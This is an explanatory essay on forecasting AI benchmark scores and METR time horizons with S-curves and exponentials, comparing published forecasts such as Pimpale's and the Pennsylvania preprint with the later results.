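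An inflection point far in the past would have left a visible slowdown, so data without one rule it out. Inflection points far in the future all produce nearly the same exponential start, so the data cannot distinguish between them. A few slightly low scores at the end of the record can therefore make an inflection point in the near future look like the best fit.

The estimated plateau has a related bias. An inflection point near the present implies a plateau at about twice the current level. For the benchmark in the example, a forecast made after one year would tend to put the plateau at about 16%. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating such an estimate as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think growth slows strongly from the beginning.

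Forecasters can go on predicting the end of growth too early for a long time, as they did with oil. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Later forecasters kept announcing an imminent peak while production kept rising. In July 2020 a peer-reviewed study using a logistic model predicted a total of about 14 million Covid-19 infections worldwide. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times that many cases.

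### How far a known ceiling helps

Benchmarks are easier to forecast than oil production or epidemics in one respect, because a percentage score has a known upper limit. Sandberg and colleagues discuss a rule of thumb that forecasts become reliable once a curve has passed a third of its asymptote. They think the rule could be trusted only if the asymptote comes from independent evidence. An audit of the benchmark can provide some of that evidence.

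They also tested whether knowing the growth rate helps. They took five noisy points from the lower half of a logistic curve with an asymptote of 1, estimated the asymptote, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. This is weaker evidence than it seems that knowing the growth rate helps. Before using any data, they treated every asymptote between 0 and 2 as equally likely, and the average of that range is 1, the true value. Individual estimates also varied slightly more when the growth rate was known.

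The pace of progress is uncertain even when the ceiling is known. Suppose the forecaster in the example knows that the ceiling is 100% but has only the scores of 2% and 8.4%, measured a year apart. The growth rate estimated from those scores is 1.5 a year, with a standard error of about 0.36 from sampling alone. The pace can also change after the forecast.

| Growth rate | Score after four years | Time to reach 80% |
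|---|---|---|
| 1.5 throughout | 89% | 3.5 years |
| 1.2 throughout | 71% | 4.4 years |
| 1.8 throughout | 96% | 2.9 years |
| 1.5 in the first year, then half as fast | 46% | 6.0 years |
| 1.5 in the first year, then twice as fast | 99.9% | 2.3 years |

The last two rows are realistic, since the best models' gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 6 points a year to 14 and then to about 22. The benchmark's ceiling limits how far a forecast score can be too low, but the forecast date of the plateau can still be wrong by years.

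#### A test on GPQA Diamond

Scores on GPQA Diamond show how much knowing the ceiling helps in predicting the rest of a curve. By late June 2024, six models had set records in Epoch AI's series, from GPT-4's 31% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 54%. One can fit a logistic curve with a floor of 25% to these six scores and extend it to July 2025, when Grok 4 scored 87%.

| Assumed ceiling | Typical miss on the six scores | Forecast for July 2025 | Actual score |
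|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | 1.7 points | 70% | 87% |
| 97% | 1.9 points | 83% | 87% |

The lower ceiling is the bottom of the range that GPQA's lead author gave for the share of sound questions. It fits the early scores slightly better, but its forecast is 17 points too low. With a ceiling of 97%, the forecast is four points too low, and the curve reaches 87% about three months late. The choice of 97% benefits from hindsight, but the obvious ceiling of 100% does just as well, giving a forecast of 84%.

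The remaining error is in the expected direction, since reasoning models arrived three months after the last of the six scores and no one could have predicted their arrival from those scores.

### Forecasts for the start of 2026

In February 2025 Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts for three benchmarks on which models work as agents. They first compared six ways of predicting the frontier score. Two of the methods fit an S-curve directly to release dates or to training compute. The other four take two steps, first predicting a measure of general capability with a straight line and then converting it into a benchmark score with an S-curve:

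capability = c · (date or log of compute) + d

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(e · capability + f)))

The constants c, d, e and f were estimated from the data. One capability measure was the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The other, PC-1, was the single number that best summarises a model's scores on many benchmarks.

To test the methods, the researchers divided 38 models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, for frontier models on six question-answering and reasoning benchmarks.

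| Starting point | Directly to the score | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |

The two-step route helped when it started from release dates, but the route from compute through Elo performed worst of all. These differences are noisy because they come from few frontier models. Some test periods lasted only two months, so the test is a weak guide to forecasts a year ahead.

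Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo ratings from release dates, then benchmark scores from Elo, because Elo ratings were available for almost all leading models. They made separate forecasts for their own simple agent software and for the best public systems. There were no public results from more elaborate systems on RE-Bench, where a score of 1 matches human experts.

| Benchmark | January 2026, simple software | January 2026, best systems | Target | Expected date | 95% interval |
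|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1 | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

The dates for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench are for the best systems. Systems with simple software were expected to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2028.

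The forecast for the best score on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026 was about six points above the actual record of 80.9%. The researchers had warned that their forecast might be too low, because their method ignored the growing use of computation at test time. Their predicted date for reaching 90% was much more accurate. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April, a month after that date.

Faulty tasks may explain part of the error in January. The forecast assumed a ceiling of 100%, but OpenAI's audit later found serious faults in at least 16% of the tasks. The forecast rise from 62.2%, the best public result with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to 87% is a gain of 1.4 logits. With a ceiling of 90%, the same gain would lead to 81%, very close to the actual score. The match is partly luck, since a new fit with the lower ceiling would have a steeper slope, and the record later reached 95%, above that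 ceiling.

The 54% forecast is harder to judge because it applies to the researchers' own simple software, and scores from other set-ups are not comparable. The interval for RE-Bench covers almost eight years, so hardly any outcome could contradict it. All the intervals extend much further after the expected date than before it, because a slightly slower pace greatly delays the last part of an S-curve.

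Other forecasts for SWE-bench Verified also predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, predicted a score of 85% by the end of August 2025. Around the release of GPT-5 that month, a commenter in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025) pointed out that the record was only 75%.

### Forecasting through a common capability scale

The Elo ratings in these forecasts put all models on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index can also do this, since it estimates each model's capability along with each benchmark's difficulty and slope. A forecaster extends the capability trend to a future date, subtracts the benchmark's difficulty, multiplies by its slope and converts the result into a score. The predicted pace of progress then comes from the whole history of AI models, and the forecaster needs the benchmark's own scores only to estimate its difficulty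 and slope.

Those two numbers are hard to estimate while scores are near the floor. Suppose a model with an index value of 150 scores 2% on a new benchmark. The logit of 2% is −3.9, so slope times (150 − difficulty) must equal −3.9. Many combinations satisfy this equation:

| Slope | Difficulty | Time to 50% at 14 points a year | Time to 50% at 22 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21, as on ARC-AGI | 169 | 16 months | 10 months |
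| 0.08, as on WeirdML | 199 | 3.5 years | 2.2 years |

A second model's score could help determine the slope, but only if it differs clearly from the first model's. With scores of 1% and 2% on a few hundred items, the difference would be too small to distinguish from noise.

Ho and colleagues warn that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most of the scores lie on the flat early part of the curve. One reason for such a bias is that a score of zero rules out an easy benchmark but is compatible with any difficulty above a certain level. If difficulty is overestimated, forecasts of when scores will rise on new benchmarks will tend to be too late.

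They judged FrontierMath Tier 4 to be among the hardest benchmarks, which they thought were still well beyond the models of late 2025. About ten months later, a model solved every problem in the benchmark's corrected version. That fits their warning, but it doesn't show how large the bias was, because the corrections made high scores possible and progress also sped up.

The capability trend can change as well. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the data available at the start of September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year. They chose this date as a hard test because reasoning models appeared just afterwards.

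To see how quickly a forecaster could notice such a change, they simulated benchmark results in which the pace of progress suddenly doubled. With moderate noise, their method detected the change within two to three months if all developers' models sped up. But in simulations without any change, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, so a forecaster who revised their estimate of the pace at every alarm would often be reacting to noise.

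### The dispute over METR's time horizon

In 2026 researchers disagreed about whether an S-curve also describes METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR had fitted an exponential curve and argued that its data could not be used to tell when, if ever, a plateau would come.

Three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania took the opposite view in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a preprint dated 9 February 2026. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint. The curve typically missed the horizons by about 5 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential.

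That comparison favours the logistic curve, as the paper acknowledges. The three researchers chose their curve to minimise errors measured in minutes, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. The horizons range from seconds to hours, so measuring errors in minutes gives the oldest models almost no influence, since doubling a horizon of a few seconds changes it by less than a minute. The few newest models then determine nearly the whole curve. The logistic also has three parameters to the exponential's two, which gives it an advantage because the researchers measured the fit on the same data they had used to choose the parameters.

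They proposed a second model in which capability is the product of two S-curves, one for base models and one for reasoning. In this model, reasoning took over as gains from larger base models slowed, and the two together looked like an exponential. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Without another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, progress would then level off. The model's forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and fall below it afterward.

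The paper presents a plateau as a plausible alternative to continued exponential growth, not a firm forecast. This is reasonable, since the data available at the time could rule out neither. The specific inflection points, June 2025 and June 2026, deserve less trust because both fall within about seven months of the last model in the data, released in November 2025, and fitted curves tend to place inflection points near the end of the data.

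#### What later models showed

The simple logistic curve soon proved wrong. It implied a plateau at roughly 200 minutes, because the longest time horizons were about 100 minutes around its inflection point.

In January 2026, before the preprint appeared, METR measured a time horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the preprint's 15 models. The 95% interval for that estimate, from 170 to 729 minutes, still included 200 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the next measurement, a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Its interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, was entirely above 200 minutes.

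Part of the difference comes from METR's new set of tasks, which raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55%. Raising the plateau by the same percentage would put it at 310 minutes, or 5.2 hours, still just below the interval for Opus 4.6. The two-part model is harder to test because its forecasts differed little from METR's until the summer.

Scott Alexander gives the preprint first place in a list of misidentified S-curves in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. The essay asks anyone who expects a trend to bend soon to explain what will cause the bend. Without such an explanation, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a process will on average continue for about as long as it has lasted so far. If a trend has lasted a years, one common version of the rule is

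chance that it ends within the next x years = x / (a + x)

Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which makes it about seven years old. The chance that the trend ends within two years is then 2/9, or 22%.

The result depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander also describes the rule as measuring the time since a trend last changed, and Ho and colleagues found a change in the pace of AI progress in spring 2024. Counted from then, the trend was about two years old in spring 2026, which raises the chance of another change within two years to 50%. That change could be a slowdown or another speed-up.

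Sandberg and colleagues accept a similar rule for estimating an inflection point when the start of the process is known, but advise caution. The rule is most useful when nothing else is known. When the score on a benchmark is 90%, the distance to the ceiling is much better evidence than the age of the trend.

Alexander is right that an S-curve fitted to early data is poor evidence that progress is about to slow. But the same data are also too weak to show that progress will stay exponential, even if an exponential fits them well.

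### Why a time horizon need not level off

A benchmark eventually runs out of items for models to solve, but tasks measured by human working time can always be made longer. As long as capability grows steadily and each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty, the horizon (the length of task that models can complete) grows exponentially.

The second condition holds only in part. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. On METR's new tasks, the time horizon was 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4 and an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so leading models crossed this range between March 2023 and February 2025. Some of the rapid growth in that period may therefore reflect how task length relates to difficulty rather than faster progress. Nguyen and Fithian's curve is close to a straight line for longer tasks, which gives no reason to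 expect another such change beyond 30 minutes.

An error in the estimated pace changes a forecast much more when the measure has no ceiling. METR's January 2026 update gave three doubling times, each based on a different set of models. The table uses each one to project from Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025 to the end of 2026.

| Models included | Doubling time | Time horizon at the end of 2026 |
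|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 22 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 43 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 118 hours |

All three rows describe exponential growth, yet the highest forecast is more than five times the lowest. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By early March, after the estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra considered that forecast much too conservative.

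Errors in the level of the time horizons matter less than errors in how fast they grow. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%, or about half a doubling. At the fastest of the three rates, that is between one and two months of progress.

#### When the tasks run out

METR estimates the time horizon from a limited set of tasks, so once a model completes most of the longest ones, its score levels off and its horizon becomes hard to measure. The uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6's horizon spans 3.6 doublings, or almost eleven months of progress at the 89-day rate. In January, only 31 of METR's 228 tasks were estimated to take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. These limits would make it hard to recognise either a real plateau in the models' abilities or a further speed-up.

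METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially. This is evidence against a plateau in 2026, including the one the preprint's two-part model implies.

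The measured growth rate applies mainly to tasks that a program can check, such as programming. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers find it harder to use reinforcement learning on tasks like these, because success is difficult to define or slow to confirm. The growth rate on programming tasks may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly scores will rise on a benchmark of research judgment.
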